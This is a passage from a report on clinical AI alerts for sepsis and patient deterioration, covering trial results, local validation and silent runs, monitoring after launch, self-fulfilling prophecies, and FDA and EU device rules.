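The next trial, which Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe, Clark and their co-workers described in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, showed no such benefit. It covered 10,422 visits to an 85-bed cardiology and heart surgery ward at the University of Virginia. Groups of beds had either usual care or a screen showing how each patient's risk was changing, calculated partly from continuous heart and breathing signals. Staff received training but did not have to respond in any particular way.

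The display did not change the main outcome, which combined death, emergency transfer to intensive care, emergency intubation, cardiac arrest and emergency surgery. The trial's main weakness is that staff moved 11% of the patients into or out of beds with a display, and the analysis excluded these patients from the time they moved. Staff tended to move sicker patients to beds with a display. This suggests that they valued the information, but it also means the trial lost some of the patients the display was most likely to help.

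Two trials in emergency departments measured how quickly patients were treated. In Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without it, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. In the US, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomised 598 patients with sepsis in 2022. For half of them, Epic's first sepsis model alerted the emergency staff and a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report the results.

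| | Alert | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Time to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Days alive and out of hospital, of the first 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

In intensive care too, decision support usually improves treatment without a clear effect on survival. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients in total, five testing AI and five testing conventional decision support. Eight trials reported an improvement in at least one measure of the care process, such as earlier recognition of deterioration, but only two reported lower mortality.

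Those two trials tested a sepsis prediction model and a machine learning early-warning system, so they are probably Shimabukuro and colleagues' trial and the CONCERN trial. If so, the evidence that AI alerts reduce deaths in intensive care consists of one trial with 22 deaths and another in which 53 of the 74 units were ordinary wards. CONCERN would also account for about 60% of the patients in the review.

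### Weak models or weak responses

Weak models are one possible explanation for these mixed results. Epic's first model missed most cases in Michigan, and staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Staff understandably ignore alerts that are wrong seven times out of eight. TREWS's alerts were more often right, and clinicians evaluated 89% of them.

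The other explanation is that the outcome depends mostly on what staff do after an alert. The trial by Tarabichi and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because patients benefited from the same model that had performed so poorly in Michigan. The pharmacist may be the reason they benefited, since a second person knew that the patient needed antibiotics. But the model may also have been more accurate in this trial, which took place only in an emergency department, where sepsis seems easier to predict than later in a hospital stay.

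The New Jersey researchers also favour this explanation. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". But their study cannot confirm this explanation, because all the hospitals introduced the score and the new response together.

The passive display in Virginia, which required no response from staff, can't fully explain the failure there. CONCERN's icon was also passive, and its hospitals left their rules for responding to deterioration unchanged. The Virginia score did contain useful information, as patients with a large spike in risk stayed 6.8 days, compared with 3.4 days for others. But staff on a cardiology ward already watch heart and breathing signals closely, and CONCERN may have done better because it gave doctors information they didn't already have. The Virginia trial was also much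 smaller, so it may have failed to detect a modest benefit.

The two explanations are compatible, because the benefit of an alert is roughly a product:

deaths prevented = patients caught whom staff would have missed × share of alerts acted on × chance that earlier treatment saves the patient

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with sepsis, and earlier treatment would save one in ten of the patients staff would otherwise have missed. The table uses the 7% from Michigan and a hypothetical better model that catches 20%. It also uses the response rates reported for the Epic model (13%) and TREWS (89%).

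| Patients caught whom staff would have missed | Staff act on 13% of alerts | Staff act on 89% of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (7%) | 1 death prevented | 6 deaths prevented |
| 200 (20%) | 3 deaths prevented | 18 deaths prevented |

In this example, improving the response helps more than improving the model, but only because the response had more room to improve. The two also affect each other, since staff are unlikely to keep acting on 89% of alerts if nearly all are false.

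On balance, the evidence supports the need for a good response, but it does not show that the model is unimportant, because none of these trials varied one while keeping the other fixed. To test the model's effect, a trial could give every hospital the same rapid response programme, then randomly assign half of them to trigger it with a neural network and half with a simple rule based on vital signs. Any difference in deaths would then be due to the model.

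Results from wards may also not apply to intensive care. In New Jersey, the alert brought a specialist team to patients whom ward nurses might have seen only every few hours. With CONCERN, more patients went to intensive care, perhaps early enough to survive. Mrs Keller is already in intensive care, with a nurse close by and a monitor that sounds when her blood pressure drops. An alert at the end of hour 6 would help her only if it showed her doctors something they had not already noticed and they had a treatment that works better when started early.

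## What should be shown before and after an alert goes live

The case for showing Mrs Keller's doctors an alert at the end of hour 6 depends on five premises. The alert can fail on any one of them, even if it does well on the other four.

| Premise | How it could fail | Study that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate at this hospital | It learned another hospital's habits | Test on local past records, then a silent run |
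| The alert comes early enough | Her doctor has already decided on norepinephrine | Silent run |
| Staff notice the alert and act on it | Nobody opens it, or nobody believes it | Small supervised use |
| The action helps | Starting treatment earlier makes no difference | Randomised or stepped-wedge trial |
| False alarms do less harm than true ones do good | Other patients get fluid they do not need | The same trial, then continued monitoring |

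Each stage costs more or exposes more patients to the alert than the one before, so it makes sense to run them in this order. A test on past records affects no patient, but it can make a model look better than it is. For example, a database may list a lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the result reached the computer an hour later. A silent run, in which the model scores live patients but staff cannot see its output, reveals such delays. Researchers can also compare the alerts with the times of doctors' first orders to check how many alerts would have come before those orders.

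In supervised use, one or two units see the alert while a project team watches and can switch it off. The team records how many alerts staff open, how soon they act and what they do. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, suggest sending sepsis alerts to the patient's own team with plots of recent trends and a time limit for responding. Supervised use can show whether staff find this helpful, but it involves far too few patients to show whether the alert reduces deaths.

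Accuracy on past records cannot show how many bad outcomes an alert will prevent. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) argue that without data on the intervention itself, researchers must either make strong assumptions to estimate this number or settle for a best case. For example, if a model flags 80 of 100 patients whose circulation later fails, the best case is that the alert prevents all 80 failures.

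A trial compares patients whose doctors saw the alert with patients whose doctors did not. Randomising individual patients is awkward, because a nurse who sees alerts for one patient may become more watchful with the next. Researchers therefore often randomise whole units. This takes more patients, since those in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. The required number grows by the factor

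1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of patients per unit and r is the correlation between patients in the same unit. With 150 patients per unit and r = 0.01, the factor is 2.49. The 1,450 patients per group needed to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 16% then become about 3,600, from 24 units.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every unit starts without the alert and switches it on at a randomly chosen date. Hospitals may find this easier to accept because every unit eventually gets the alert. But most of the data with the alert come from late in the trial, so the analysis has to separate the alert's effect from other improvements over the same period.

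Not every hospital needs its own trial. If a trial elsewhere has shown that earlier treatment helps, the finding may well apply to similar patients who receive the same treatment. The model's accuracy and the staff's response to its alerts depend more on the hospital, so both need local evidence.

### How long a silent run must last

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who do not. If 5% of patients have the event, this takes 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 stays. The Salzburg unit, with about 2,400 stays a year, would take about ten months to reach that number. Circulatory failure, as defined in Bern, affected about 31% of patients, so about 320 stays would be enough. Hourly predictions do not add to the count, because 50 predictions for the same patient are far from independent.

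In 2021, Richard Riley and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed number with a calculation. Researchers first decide how precisely they need to know each measure of performance, then work out the number of patients for each and use the largest. For the ratio of observed to predicted events, the formula is

n = (1 − p) / (p × s²)

where p is the share of patients with the event and s is the acceptable standard error of the ratio's logarithm. To know the ratio to within about 10%, s must be 0.049. At p = 5% this gives about 8,000 stays, four times as many as the rule of thumb.

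The table shows the approximate range in which 95% of results would fall for a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.80, scored once per stay.

| Measure | True value | 2,000 stays (100 events) | 8,000 stays (400 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72–88% | 76–84% |
| Observed / predicted events | 1 | 0.83–1.21 | 0.91–1.10 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.9–1.1 |

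A silent run with 100 events would therefore reveal a badly broken model, but it could easily miss an AUROC loss of 0.055. In Boston, the eICU sepsis model of Rockenschaub and colleagues fell short of the local model by that amount. The number of patients needed also depends on the model. If its AUROC is 0.70 instead of 0.80, the predicted risks lie closer together, and estimating the calibration slope with the same precision takes about twice as many patients.

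### One model for every hospital or a test at each

Researchers disagree about whether developers should aim for models that work everywhere. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) note that many medical journals require results from outside hospitals, and that vendors can spread their development costs if one product suits every customer. A better, scientific reason to aim for general models is that a model that predicts well at many different hospitals is more likely to have learned about the disease than about one hospital's routines.

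General models also need a way to handle unfamiliar patients. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, examine selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer when it is likely to be wrong. COMPOSER can similarly return "indeterminate". Withholding doubtful predictions makes a general model safer, but a hospital with unusual patients might get few answers from it.

Futoma and colleagues respond that making a model broadly applicable often makes it less accurate at individual hospitals. In their example, hospital A builds a model that helps staff prevent outbreaks of a contagious bowel infection. The model performs poorly at hospital B, which lacks hospital A's programme for controlling antibiotic use. They argue that this is no reason for hospital A to stop using it. They want developers to find out when and why a model works. Hospital A would then know to update its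 model if the antibiotic programme ended.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, point out that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they represent the hospitals that will use the model. They propose that each hospital test the model on its own past records, then do a silent run, and repeat the validation regularly after launch.

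According to *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index*, the developers had tested their models on a "simulated children's hospital" of 7,054 admissions from their multi-hospital database before the models were evaluated at a real children's hospital in Washington. The AUROCs were about 0.95 at the simulated hospital, but at the real one the models ranked patients hardly better than chance.

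The best objection to local validation is that it takes time and expertise that a small hospital may not have. A hospital with 400 ICU stays a year and an event rate of 5% would need five years to collect 100 events, and its staff and software may change in that time. It may also have nobody who can extract the data, and too few patients to train its own model instead.

Even a small test is useful, though. After one year, with 20 events, the hospital could estimate an AUROC of 0.80 to within about 0.12. That would be enough to detect a failure like the one in Washington, but not a drop of 0.05. Similar small hospitals could also pool the results of their silent runs, or require the vendor to pay for the test.

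The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Futoma and colleagues accept that data from many hospitals can make models more general, and that generality is desirable when the aim is to understand a disease. External validation is useful for rejecting weak models early and for choosing between products, but it cannot replace a local test, because a model that passes at ten hospitals can still fail at another.

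### Why a working alert lowers its own score

Repeating a validation after launch is hard because the alert changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a silent run covers 2,000 patients. The model flags 400, of whom 100 go into circulatory failure, as do 25 patients it did not flag. The hospital then switches on the alert. The next 2,000 patients are just like the first, but staff treat the flagged ones early and prevent 40 of the 100 failures.

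| | Silent run | Alert in use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who go into failure | 100 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| All patients who go into failure | 125 | 85 |

The 40 patients who benefited now count as false alarms, so anyone who tracked only accuracy would conclude that the model had got worse, even though about a third fewer patients went into failure.

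Retraining the model on the new records could undo the benefit. If the alert threshold were 20% and all the flagged patients had a predicted risk of 25%, the retrained model would predict a risk of only 15% for such patients. The alerts would stop, staff would no longer treat these patients early, and the 40 failures would return. Youssef and colleagues suggest adjusting a model with data from its silent run, which avoids this problem because nobody has acted on the predictions.

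*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same problem in predicting which patients will return to hospital. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments mainly for patients with a high predicted risk, an AUROC that does not account for those appointments is biased.

### Accurate models that do harm

A model can also stay accurate while it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to choose the patients most likely to survive six months, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most. With invented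 numbers, the result might look like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Fifteen more patients have died, and the model looks better than before because the patients it predicted would die are now even more likely to die.

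Something similar could happen in intensive care if doctors used a predicted risk of death to decide whose treatment to continue. Futoma and colleagues point out that many ICU patients die after doctors stop their treatment, so a model of mortality partly predicts the decision to stop. If a high predicted risk led doctors to stop treatment sooner, the prediction would help cause the death.

Alerts usually prompt extra treatment for patients at high risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case in which nobody received the treatment before the alert went live. If the treatment then helps the flagged patients, the AUROC falls, and if it harms them, the AUROC rises. A higher AUROC after launch could therefore mean that the treatment is harming patients.

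The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. ICU doctors already treat the patients who look sickest, so the rule does not apply directly. The AUROC may also fall because the model fits the new hospital poorly. Still, the result shows that a hospital cannot tell whether the alert is helping just from a rise or fall in AUROC after launch.

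They also prove that, in the same simple setting, if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. That is fine for a forecast of how many ventilators a unit will need tonight, but it means that an alert meant to prevent organ failure has not prevented any.

### Monitoring an alert in use

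One way to check accuracy after launch is to look only at patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since it cannot have changed their outcomes. Their AUROC would still be misleading because most of them had low predicted risks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose comparing untreated patients with the same predicted risk over time. This works under either of two conditions:

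- among patients with the same predicted risk and the same other recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how they would have done without treatment
- the choice does depend on something unrecorded, but the resulting bias stays constant

Suppose doctors treat the patients who look worst, so that among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20%, only 14% have the event. This rate is too low to represent all patients, but if it later rises to 20% while the bias stays the same, the model has probably become less accurate.

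Feng and colleagues detect such changes with a cumulative sum. In its basic form, this method adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions and gives a warning when the total passes a limit. Random errors mostly cancel, while a small but persistent error builds up. The team tested their version on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. It gave a warning during the COVID-19 pandemic when the model was not updated, whereas a continually retrained model stayed well calibrated.

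In an ICU, both conditions are doubtful. Doctors act on information that may not be in the record, and their trust in the alert may grow or fade, which changes the bias. If they treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated patients with high predictions remain, and a loss of accuracy takes longer to detect.

A hospital could instead hide a random tenth of the alerts. The outcomes of patients with hidden alerts would show how accurate the model still is, and comparing them with those of the other flagged patients would show whether the alert helps. But in the example above, estimating the failure rate among patients with hidden alerts to within five percentage points would take about 290 hidden alerts, or 14,400 stays, which is six years in Salzburg. Hiding alerts would also be hard to justify once a trial had shown that the alert saves lives.

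van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend tracking treatments and patient outcomes as well as accuracy, including in groups of patients chosen in advance. For a sepsis alert, this could mean counting deaths, antibiotic courses and the number of patients who received antibiotics without having an infection. Such before-and-after comparisons have the weakness seen in the New Jersey study, since other changes in care may explain the result. They can still prompt an investigation if deaths rise or antibiotic use doubles.

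Checking the data feed is simpler. The supplement to Rossetti and colleagues' *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024) describes how the CONCERN software checked that every variable was arriving in its usual volume and emailed the team if something was wrong. Such a check would catch a renamed column like those that spoiled predictions after the Boston hospital changed its software.

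Another risk for CONCERN was that nurses might document their work differently once they saw the icon, and its predictions depend on that documentation. Rossetti and colleagues had originally allowed for a new version of the model every three months. On their advisory board's recommendation, they checked the model's performance at the first health system, where it went live in 2020, before starting at the second in 2021. They found no need for an update and kept the same version throughout the trial.

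### When an alert is a medical device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- it does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as a single test result
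- it gives recommendations to a health professional, without directing the decision
- it lets the professional review the reasons, so that they need not rely mainly on the software

The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. Under this guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. This bias gets worse under time pressure.

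*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives examples close to the models described here. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's records and alerts staff is a device. So is software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, because hourly readings form a pattern. By this standard, nearly any software that uses a recurrent or convolutional network to issue alerts in an ICU would be a device. Software that forecasts how many ventilators the whole unit will need might not be, because the law separately excludes software for hospital administration.

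A company must generally obtain FDA clearance or approval before selling such a device. To get clearance, it usually has to show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, which often doesn't require a trial that measures patient outcomes. The review therefore covers the alert's accuracy more thoroughly than whether it helps patients.

A company can also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the model, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. The company can then make those changes without a new application, and they may include adapting the model to individual hospitals. van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's principles for such plans focus mostly on predictive performance, which would not reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

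Some American rules are still unfinished. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering their whole period of use. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency aimed to finalise its guidance on such devices over the coming year.

This system isn't well suited to models that hospitals build for themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

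### The European rules

In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device. Its class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An alert for organ failure would probably fall into class IIb, for decisions that could cause a serious deterioration in health, or class III, for those that could cause death. In both classes, an independent body must assess the product before it can be sold. Afterwards, the manufacturer must collect data on how the product performs and report serious incidents.

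Hospitals may build and use their own devices without this outside assessment if they meet certain conditions. For example, they must explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs, and they may not pass the device to another organisation. A hospital that trains a model on its own patients could use this exemption, but a neighbouring hospital could not simply copy the model.

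The EU's AI Act adds duties for medical devices that contain AI and need an outside assessment. Manufacturers will have to use training data that suit the places where the product will be used, which is directly relevant to distribution shift. Hospitals will have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to ICU alerts. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

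### Reporting standards

Three checklists describe what researchers should report at different stages. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop a prediction model or test its accuracy. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early use with real patients, including how staff interact with the system. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials. None of them sets a minimum standard of performance, so a study can meet all the reporting requirements even if the alert is useless.

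Under CONSORT-AI, researchers must state which version of the model they used, how they handled missing or poor data, and how the model's output contributed to decisions. They must also report an analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. In the CONCERN supplement, which applies CONSORT-AI, Rossetti and colleagues defined an error as a failure by the software to produce an hourly score, so a green icon for a patient who was about to die would not count as one.

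The table matches the rules and checklists to the five premises.

| Premise | Device rules in the US and EU | Checklist | What the hospital still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate here | The maker shows accuracy for the intended patients | TRIPOD+AI | Accuracy for its own patients |
| Early enough | Covered only if the maker claims an early warning | TRIPOD+AI, in part | Whether alerts come before its doctors act |
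| Staff notice and act | The maker tests whether people can use the product safely | DECIDE-AI | How its own staff respond |
| The action helps | Often no trial with patient outcomes | CONSORT-AI | Whether its care resembles that in the trial |
| False alarms do less harm than true ones do good | The maker weighs risks and reports serious incidents | CONSORT-AI | Extra work and unnecessary treatment |

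Device clearance does not require a hospital to run a purchased alert silently first. The hospital can start showing alerts to staff as soon as the software is connected, unless its own policy or vendor contract requires a silent run.
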